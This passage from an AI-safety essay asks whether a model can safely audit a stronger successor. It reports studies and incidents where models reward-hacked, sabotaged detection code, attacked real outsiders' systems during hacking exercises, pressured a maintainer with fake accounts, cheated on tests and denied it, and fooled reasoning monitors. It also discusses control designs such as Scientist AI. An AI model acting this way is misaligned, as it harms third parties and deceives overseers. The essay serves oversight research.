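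The control dataset had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. Both models were trained to write the same flawed code, so the skill alone did not cause the hostility.

Weaker inhibition alone doesn't explain the insecure-code model's hostility either. Betley and colleagues trained another model to comply with harmful requests, and it accepted about 65% of those on a standard test but rarely volunteered anything hostile. The insecure-code model accepted only about 4%.

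In another variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain marker. The model was hostile when the marker was present but otherwise seemed normal, so an auditor who never used the marker would have found nothing wrong.

### Learning to cheat in real training

No laboratory would train a commercial model on thousands of hidden security holes, but laboratories do train models on tasks with flawed scoring. Models learn to exploit the flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

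The researchers began with a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks on which those cheats would work. When the model learned to cheat, its scores also rose on all their tests of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to do what those tests measured. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned.

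One test closely resembled N's job. The researchers asked the model to work on the code of a safety project for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of runs, the model tried to sabotage the code in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the model's misalignment. After training on human ratings of chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in such conversations but remained misaligned in many tasks where it acted as an agent. Staff who judged it only by talking to it would have trusted it with code that it might sabotage.

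It worked much better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting and would help the researchers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of runs, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behavior during training so that learning it does not change how the model behaves when nobody has asked for it. Anthropic said it had started using the method to train Claude.

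### Why the framing matters

The teaching control and inoculation prompting probably work for the same reason. A language model has learned from its training text what many kinds of people do, and each new example is evidence about which kind of character it should play. An assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but one that supplies it to a teacher who asked for it is doing its job.

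An invented calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that its character is hostile and a 99% chance that it is well-meaning. A hostile assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one would leave a flaw in 1% by accident. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of hostility by 50:

- after one flawed program, the odds are 50 to 99, or 34%
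- after two, they are 2,500 to 99, or 96%

If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it equally often. Each example would then multiply the odds of hostility by 1, so the chance would stay at 1% however many examples the model saw. Training does not literally do this calculation, but there is some evidence of characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of persona. A "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

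These results count against the view that practising a role has no effect on the model. They also count against the stronger version of the fourth premise, because the same practice had opposite effects depending on who had asked for it. Yudkowsky could reply that training changed only which persona the model presents, and that something else may lie behind every persona. The experiments don't rule that out, but they provide no evidence for it either.

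If the laboratory's staff train N to write attacks for red teaming, they should state in the training examples that they asked for the attacks and why. For other jobs, they could instead remove N's knowledge of attacks, but a red teamer needs that knowledge.

A drawback of this method is that an inoculated model is still able to cheat and has learned that cheating is fine when someone has permitted it. Its good behavior then depends on how carefully it checks whether the permission applies, and in 2026 several models failed to check.

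### Exercises that reached real systems

AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and retrieve secret data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems belonging to outsiders during such exercises. The instructions described the model as having no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

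- Claude Mythos 5, from the same line as the Mythos Preview whose release Anthropic had restricted, published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that examine new packages. The model then entered one company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
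- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic at first blamed a simple mistake, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

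Anthropic called the other fault recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

Someone had asked the models to play attackers, and they did so without taking enough care over whom they attacked. They had therefore not become adversaries in the sense that worries Yudkowsky. Neither version of the fourth premise describes the danger of such carelessness. N could harm outsiders during a red-teaming job without being hostile to anyone, if it decided that the exercise covered whatever it could reach.

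Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic found that new monitors it tested, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. N could make the same mistake when it reads N+1's transcripts. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior.

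### When the model knows that the target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

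If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, telling it otherwise should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI with simulated replays. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the model receives a summary of its work so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 statements to that summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

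When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not change when it continued the task. With all 16 statements, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

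Six of the seven models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. A laboratory therefore learns little about how N will behave midway through a long task by asking N what would be right.

Anthropic's experiments seem to conflict with AISI's. In Anthropic's, one unambiguous line stating that a machine was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route in every run, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The most likely explanation is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the last output before the model acted, whereas AISI put its statements in a long summary that also described the attack already under way. This explanation is supported by another experiment, in which Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the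 systems named in its task were in scope and varied how many steps the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Steps since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After a few steps of its own work, the model stopped following an instruction it had obeyed when the instruction was first given. A human security tester who agreed to a list of permitted targets would still be expected to remember it the next day.

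### Does misconduct rise with capability?

AISI's work also bears on whether more capable models misbehave more often, as the stronger version of the fourth premise predicts. AISI looked for attacks on outsiders in 100 simulated scenarios with eight models, and recorded the main stated reason whenever a model did not attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
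|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Part of this pattern fits the fourth premise. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, as the models became more capable. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more skilful model with the same inclinations would have attacked more often, so skill can increase misconduct without making a model more willing.

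However, the rate fell steeply in Anthropic's later models. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

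In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the results.

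| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 1,000 similar tasks, a laboratory could expect about eight cases of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates do not follow capability. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it is one of two models that solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the exercise, a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness.

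GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may reflect ability rather than restraint, because a capable model can usually finish an ordinary task honestly and has less need to cheat. A task with no honest solution is a better test of restraint. Anthropic admitted that before the incidents it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no solution within its scope.

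Models have cheated more when the task was hacking. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found that explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed by cheating. Warnings increased cheating in four models. Some also switched methods, searching the web for answers less and probing the testing system more.

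All of these rates come from tests, which may show what a model can do under pressure more than what it tends to do. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) made this criticism in *Scheming in the wild* and looked for evidence from real use instead. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related misconduct between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. None was catastrophic, and some of the behavior they counted, such as ignoring a direct instruction, need not involve concealment. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI agents, so it doesn't show that individual models became more inclined to scheme.

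### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers can also try to shape a model's disposition directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of doing this on older Claude models. After they trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though it had not faced the training dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

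By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. This fits the character explanation. A model that practises passing one kind of test learns what to do in that kind of test, while one that practises explaining why an action would be wrong may learn something about what sort of adviser it is and apply that elsewhere.

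The September assessment offers some support from more recent training. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a test the training had not covered.

Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about such training in general. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5 fits that description, since it could say an attack was wrong when asked and then carry it out. The model in the 2025 cheating study also fits, since it behaved well in conversation but badly as an agent.

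Bad habits seem to spread more easily than good ones in these experiments partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They count a single murderous answer as a failure but require good character to appear nearly everywhere before they count it as a success. The hostility was also inconsistent, since Betley and colleagues' model gave normal answers to most of their questions.

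### Stronger models

For current models, the evidence is against the claim that an attacker's skill makes a system hostile. A model's behaviour has depended far more on what it practised, who asked for it and how it interpreted what it was doing. The evidence better supports the more modest version of the fourth premise, that nobody can check a system's disposition well enough. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of Anthropic's simulated replays of the package incident, but attacked outsiders in 1% or less of AISI's scenarios. The staff could not have predicted either figure from the other.

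These measurements are harder to trust with a stronger model because it may recognize the tests. Yudkowsky's conjecture is about minds more capable than any in these experiments, so good behavior by current models is only weak evidence against it. Framing may also become less effective. Inoculation prompting works if the model accepts the developers' account of why they want the behavior, and a more capable model may notice when that account doesn't fit the rest of its training.

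Behaviour can change a lot even from one model to the next. A laboratory that used Claude Opus 4.8 to forecast how Mythos 5 would behave in AISI's scenarios would have expected attacks in 8% of runs and seen them in 60%. Some of that gap is an artefact, because Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that about three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. To tell how much the disposition had changed, the laboratory would have had to know about this problem and rerun the test without the limit.

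## Limiting what the helper knows, models or wants

If the staff can't be sure how the helper will behave, they can try to build one that would do less harm if it behaved badly. Researchers have proposed keeping models of other minds out of the helper, leaving dangerous material out of its training, and building a helper that predicts hostile agents without having goals of its own. Each restriction also limits the alignment work the helper can do.

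### A helper that does not model minds

Some writers on AI use the word "genie" for a system that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie whose designers prevent it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. Such a genie could be brilliant at engineering but barely understand people.

A helper that does not model minds in detail would find it hard to manipulate the staff, because manipulating someone takes a fairly good model of that person. It would also find it harder to redesign itself. Arbital adds that a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, and a helper that never runs one cannot mistreat it.

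Arbital outlines two designs. In the first, the genie monitors its own reasoning, detects when a problem is starting to involve a mind, and passes that problem to the approved models. In the second, the designers use only algorithms they understand, prevent the system from improving itself, and choose its abilities so that it never becomes very good at modeling people.

Either way, the designers need a reliable boundary between minds and everything else. The self-monitoring design has to recognise every attempt to model a human or anything humans have partly affected, including tomorrow's electricity demand, which depends on when people cook dinner. If people had to approve each new subject, and the AI proposed one every second, they would face 86,400 decisions a day. A model of a mind can also be hard to recognise. In Soares's story about the biology laboratory, the AI evaded its reviewers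 after representing them as numbers in an abstract network.

The table below goes back to the research tasks sorted earlier and assumes that the approved set contains no model of a schemer.

| Task | What a behaviorist helper could do |
|---|---|
| Theory | Prove theorems about mathematics and ordinary software |
| Fixing known faults | Tune the training against a benchmark, but not write realistic conversations to train on |
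| Interpretability | Trace which internal quantities affect which, but not recognise that one represents a plan |
| Red teaming | Run a mechanical search, if someone else supplies the score |
| Designing tests | Very little, because a good test depends on what the target would notice |
| Auditing for hidden goals | Count and compare behaviors, but not explain them |
| Judging the whole body of evidence | Very little, because a schemer may have shaped the evidence |

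The staff could add a general description of schemers to the approved set, for example that a system with a hidden goal behaves better when watched. The helper could then report that N+1 writes safer code in one group of transcripts than in another. But an auditor also has to work out what goal this particular model has. *AuditBench* found that forming the right hypothesis was the hard part, and each better hypothesis about a model's goal is a more detailed model of its mind. The restriction therefore rules out the step an audit needs to succeed.

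A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If developers could nearly control an AI but ran into trouble once it started thinking about people, the AI would have a deep flaw that would probably show up in some other way. This is a good reason not to make the restriction the main safeguard, though it could still be a fallback.

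The practical difficulty is greater because language models learn from human writing, and most of their training is predicting what people will write next. The laboratory could not turn N into a behaviorist genie by instructing or retraining it, so it would have to build another kind of system. That system might be most useful for proving that the software around N+1 protects the logs and blocks network connections.

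### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers can more easily leave out particular knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards, so Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking before releasing it.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model hacking, but its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary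 programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
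|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training added 57.2 points to K3's score, and leaving out the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from the model becoming a better programmer. It is still very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, the model behind the worst of the incidents described earlier, on three new simulated networks.

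This was only a mild form of removal, because Moonshot started from K3 and the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering the data before a model's initial training can work better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing this for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The suppressed capabilities stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore them, on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reviews this work and describes careful filtering as highly effective against capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

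Weapons and hacking may differ in how much a model can work out for itself. Making a particular pathogen more dangerous depends on laboratory facts that nobody can discover by reasoning alone. Exploiting a flaw in a program depends more on reading code carefully and reasoning about what it will do, which good programmers do routinely.

Deception is probably closer to hacking in this respect. To deceive the staff, N would need to know what they believe, what they are likely to check and how to keep a story consistent. It needs the same abilities to explain results clearly, anticipate reviewers' questions and write reports without contradictions. A laboratory could delete every essay about scheming AI and still leave N with novels, histories of espionage and advice on bargaining. Deleting those too would damage its understanding of people, which would bring back the drawbacks of the behaviorist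 genie.

Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions the surprising finding that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will let through a few revealing sentences on an otherwise harmless page, which is one reason to filter individual tokens instead. But even a perfect filter applies only to training, so if N is then used to read the transcripts of a suspected schemer, it will encounter the filtered material there.

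Removing text about deception might still improve N's disposition, since a model that has read many stories about treacherous AI may learn to play that character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only filtering out discussion of misaligned AI. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the refusal. The model trained with filtering alone had seen hardly any examples of AI behavior in high-stakes situations, and was probably ignorant of deceptive misalignment.

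That ignorance would make N a poor auditor. The result is encouraging for a laboratory that wants N to audit, because N can apparently learn what misconduct looks like and become better behaved in the process. The result also fits the experiments on inoculation prompting, in which the framing of an example mattered more than its subject. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that filtering may still be necessary for especially harmful examples.

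Choosing those examples by topic may not work. In the emergent misalignment experiments, two datasets containing the same insecure code had opposite effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes having an AI read a set of training data and estimate the probability that the data would make a given model, for example, more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. Before training, developers can then remove the examples that raise the estimate. When researchers did this with real training data, the resulting models usually did better on a multiple-choice test of alignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

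### A predictor without goals of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the adversarial insight and remove the motive to misuse it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but does not try to change it. Bengio founded an organisation called LawZero in Montreal that June to build one, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

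The system would answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it considers two explanations of N+1's record. It gives a 95% probability that N+1 is honest and 5% that N+1 is a schemer waiting for a chance to plant a back door. An honest N+1 would leave a serious security hole in 0.1% of its programs by accident. A schemer would do the same when someone is watching but would plant a hole 60% of the time when nobody is. The predictor averages over the two explanations:

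- with someone watching: 0.1%
- with nobody watching: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.1%

If the staff then find a hole in a program that nobody was watching, the probability that N+1 is a schemer rises from 5% to 97%.

The predictor has taken a schemer's strategy into account without adopting it. The calculation needs only a general description of how schemers behave, not knowledge of where N+1 would put the hole, so Vinge's principle does not rule it out for a predictor less capable than N+1.

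An ordinary language model would be a risky basis for such a system, because it learns to imitate what people say, including their lies. Bengio and his co-authors would therefore label the training data. If N+1 writes "the logs are complete", the dataset records only that N+1 wrote this. It treats the completeness of the logs as a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. N+1 may have written the sentence because it is true, or because it wants the staff to believe it. The staff can ask the predictor whether the logs are complete instead of asking what someone would say about them.

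Training would reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. The predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan harder to carry out.

### The safety argument of 2026

In June 2026 the project published a formal case for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a predictor that works behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A dangerous predictor is one that would cause the harm anyway, by underestimating the risk at the right moments. The central result is an upper limit:

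chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar training scores. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group.

An invented example shows why R might be tiny. Suppose a catastrophe requires 30 particular underestimates, and an untrained predictor makes each one half the time, independently of the others. About one untrained predictor in a billion makes all 30. If training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common among equally accurate ones, the chance of getting one is at most about one in a million.

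The inequality follows easily if C is small, so the argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. Training plausibly would not favour dangerous predictors if nobody rewards them for their effects on the world. But the 30 underestimates need not be independent. A single hidden goal inside the network could produce all of them, and might come with abilities that training does reward. The 2026 paper concedes that its estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors make little difference to the training score. It also proposes comparing equally accurate predictors to test whether the features that guide training also identify the ones that behave dangerously on a stand-in task.

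The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors or questions designed to mislead the system. Misleading questions matter most to the laboratory, because N+1 would write much of the material the predictor has to judge. There is also no finished system. The paper specifies what data labelling must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it, and the predictor would not start from an existing language model. As a stopgap, the 2025 proposal suggests adapting language models as guardrails, but notes that they would not be perfectly reliable.

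### When someone acts on the answers

A predictor that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who read the answers. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month. If the predictor gives a 95% chance, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it gives a 2% chance, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would prove accurate, so something besides accuracy must determine which one the predictor gives, and therefore whether the bank fails.

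The 2025 proposal acknowledges this problem and adds that a system trained to be accurate over the long term would have a reason to make the world more predictable. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The 2026 design instead treats each possible announcement as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. Separate software, the "scaffold", chooses between self-fulfilling answers by following written rules that people can inspect. This moves the problem of several consistent answers from the predictor to the scaffold, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, and somebody still has to write a good rule for choosing among them.

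A user can also deliberately build an agent by asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. Together, the user and the predictor may pursue the goal very well if the predictor is good enough. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that requests for plans could bring back the dangers of agents, and the 2026 paper says that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

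The reply is that the goal would then be in the scaffold or the user's instructions, where other people can read it. That is better than a goal hidden among billions of numbers, but it does not make the combined system safe. Someone who searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to find plans whose outcomes the predictor has overestimated, just as the agents described earlier found errors in their scoring systems.

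The laboratory can avoid most of this in an audit. Staff can ask the predictor how likely it is that N+1 planted a flaw in a certain file, which it can answer without producing a plan, and they can check the file. The objection is much stronger if they ask the predictor how to design N+2.

### Predicting what a hostile mind would write

The staff face a different danger when they ask for what a hostile mind would say instead of for a probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, considers language models that predict text without having goals. A user could get help from such a model by describing a situation in which useful text would exist. For example, they might supply the title page of a brilliant alignment paper dated 2040 and let the model write the rest.

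To continue the paper, the model has to predict who wrote it, and by 2040 the most likely author of a brilliant paper may be a superhuman AI. If the model also predicts that many such systems will be hostile, an accurate continuation might be text that a hostile AI would write to mislead its readers. The model would then produce harmful text by predicting accurately, without having a goal of harming anyone.

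Asking for a less exceptional paper can reduce the risk. Suppose superhuman AI systems write 10% of the alignment papers in the predicted future, and half of their papers are brilliant. People write the other 90%, and one in a thousand of theirs is brilliant. A brilliant paper then has a 98% chance of having an AI author. If the user asks only for a competent paper, and a fifth of human papers and half of AI papers are competent, the chance of an AI author falls to 22%.

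Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking a model for no more ability than the task needs, and describing situations in which a human author is more likely, such as an earlier date or a world in which AI development has stopped. These remedies are least useful for the hardest problems, where no human author would be believable. Some descriptions may also be so improbable that the model has little basis for its prediction.

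An auditor could run into the same hazard more directly. Suppose the staff ask N to write the most persuasive case that a scheming N+1 could make for its own release. If N does this well, the staff will read an argument designed to persuade them to make a terrible mistake. The exercise becomes both more informative and more dangerous as N approaches N+1 in ability, because a weaker N could not reproduce N+1's best argument.

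Scientist AI reduces this hazard by returning probabilities for statements. A probability rounded to the nearest percent can take only 101 values, which leaves little room for a persuasive argument. This protection is limited because the design also produces explanations in ordinary language, and a patient user could reconstruct a long text by asking about one word at a time. The 2025 proposal would use a second copy of the system to estimate whether releasing an answer would do harm, but this helps only if that copy recognises harmful persuasion.

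### Malign hypotheses in the universal prior

Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* describes a more unusual danger. The universal prior is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. A predictor that uses it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards the programs that get an observation wrong and predicts with the rest. AIXI, the theoretical agent that seizes its own reward channel, predicts this way.

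Christiano argued that hostile minds could end up controlling such a predictor's answers, even if nobody on Earth had built one:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent beings evolve.
2. The beings may realise that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They arrange for part of their universe to display exactly what that predictor has observed so far. A program that reads off this display gets every observation right, so the predictor keeps it.
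4. When an important decision comes up, they change the display to a false prediction that serves their aims.

An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the predictor's observations come from, which may take many bits. A malign program has to specify where its own display is, but the beings can make the display easy to find and concentrate on predictors whose decisions matter. If the malign program were 10 bits shorter, it would have 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of the honest one. Past data could not correct this, because both programs fit the past perfectly.

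Arbital recommends that a behaviorist genie not model distant superintelligences, probably because of a related danger. A predictor that never simulates such minds cannot come to trust their claims.

The 2025 paper on Scientist AI replies that a hidden agenda makes an explanation longer. Ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would cut the explanation's weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would take far more than ten. This addresses the worry about an honest theory with a hostile agent added to it, but not Christiano's version, in which the agents evolve from simple laws without being written into the program, so the program may be short.

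The paper's other, stronger reply is that real predictors have limited computing power, and any computation they use on an agent's long-term plans is unavailable for predicting the data. People could not build a computer able to simulate a universe until a civilisation appears. A practical predictor might still find an approximation of such reasoning that needs less computation, and Bengio and his co-authors say that the threat needs more research.

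The 2026 paper adds that a predictor can represent malicious agents without being one. If an explanation involving such agents came to dominate, people could discover this by asking the system to explain its data. The system would also predict that the agents would do harm, so its guardrail would withhold more answers. But that assumes the malign explanation yields accurate predictions of the harm. In Christiano's scenario the beings choose the predictions, and they would presumably predict that nothing bad will happen.

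For a laboratory with a helper like N, malign programs are a much more remote concern than hostile text, because N does not search through all possible programs and cannot simulate a mind far more capable than its own. The staff can also keep their requests general. For example, they can ask N what kinds of evidence a schemer could fake without asking it to write the fake evidence.

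## Deciding whether to rely on a particular helper

Whatever restrictions the staff choose, they still have to decide which jobs to give the N they actually have. N may be fit to tune a training method and unfit to judge whether N+1 is safe, so they need a separate decision for each job. They can make it in five steps:

1. Name the task and the weakest adversary model that would serve it.
2. Measure whether N could deceive the staff if it tried.
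3. Audit N for signs that it would.
4. Ask whether anyone can check what N produces.
5. Decide how much more capable than N the target may be.

An easy answer at one step can make the other steps less important. For example, if people can fully check every result with little effort, as they can with a matrix product, N's loyalty matters much less.

The first step is mostly to split a vague request such as "audit N+1" into specific tasks. To confirm that nobody has altered the logs, N needs only an upper bound on what N+1 can do. To look for programs that N+1 wrote less carefully when it seemed unwatched, N needs a general account of how schemers behave. The staff should not ask N to predict exactly what N+1 would do with a real chance to escape, because a weaker helper cannot work this out but might well give a confident answer.

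### Whether the helper could deceive the staff

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. They reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, according to the tests. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

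Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. To protect a scheming N+1, N would need situational awareness to work out which of its reports the staff double-check, and stealth to hide a false finding in a report they don't check.

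Google DeepMind has repeated the tests on later models. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well on stealth. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the rest were uneven, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold.

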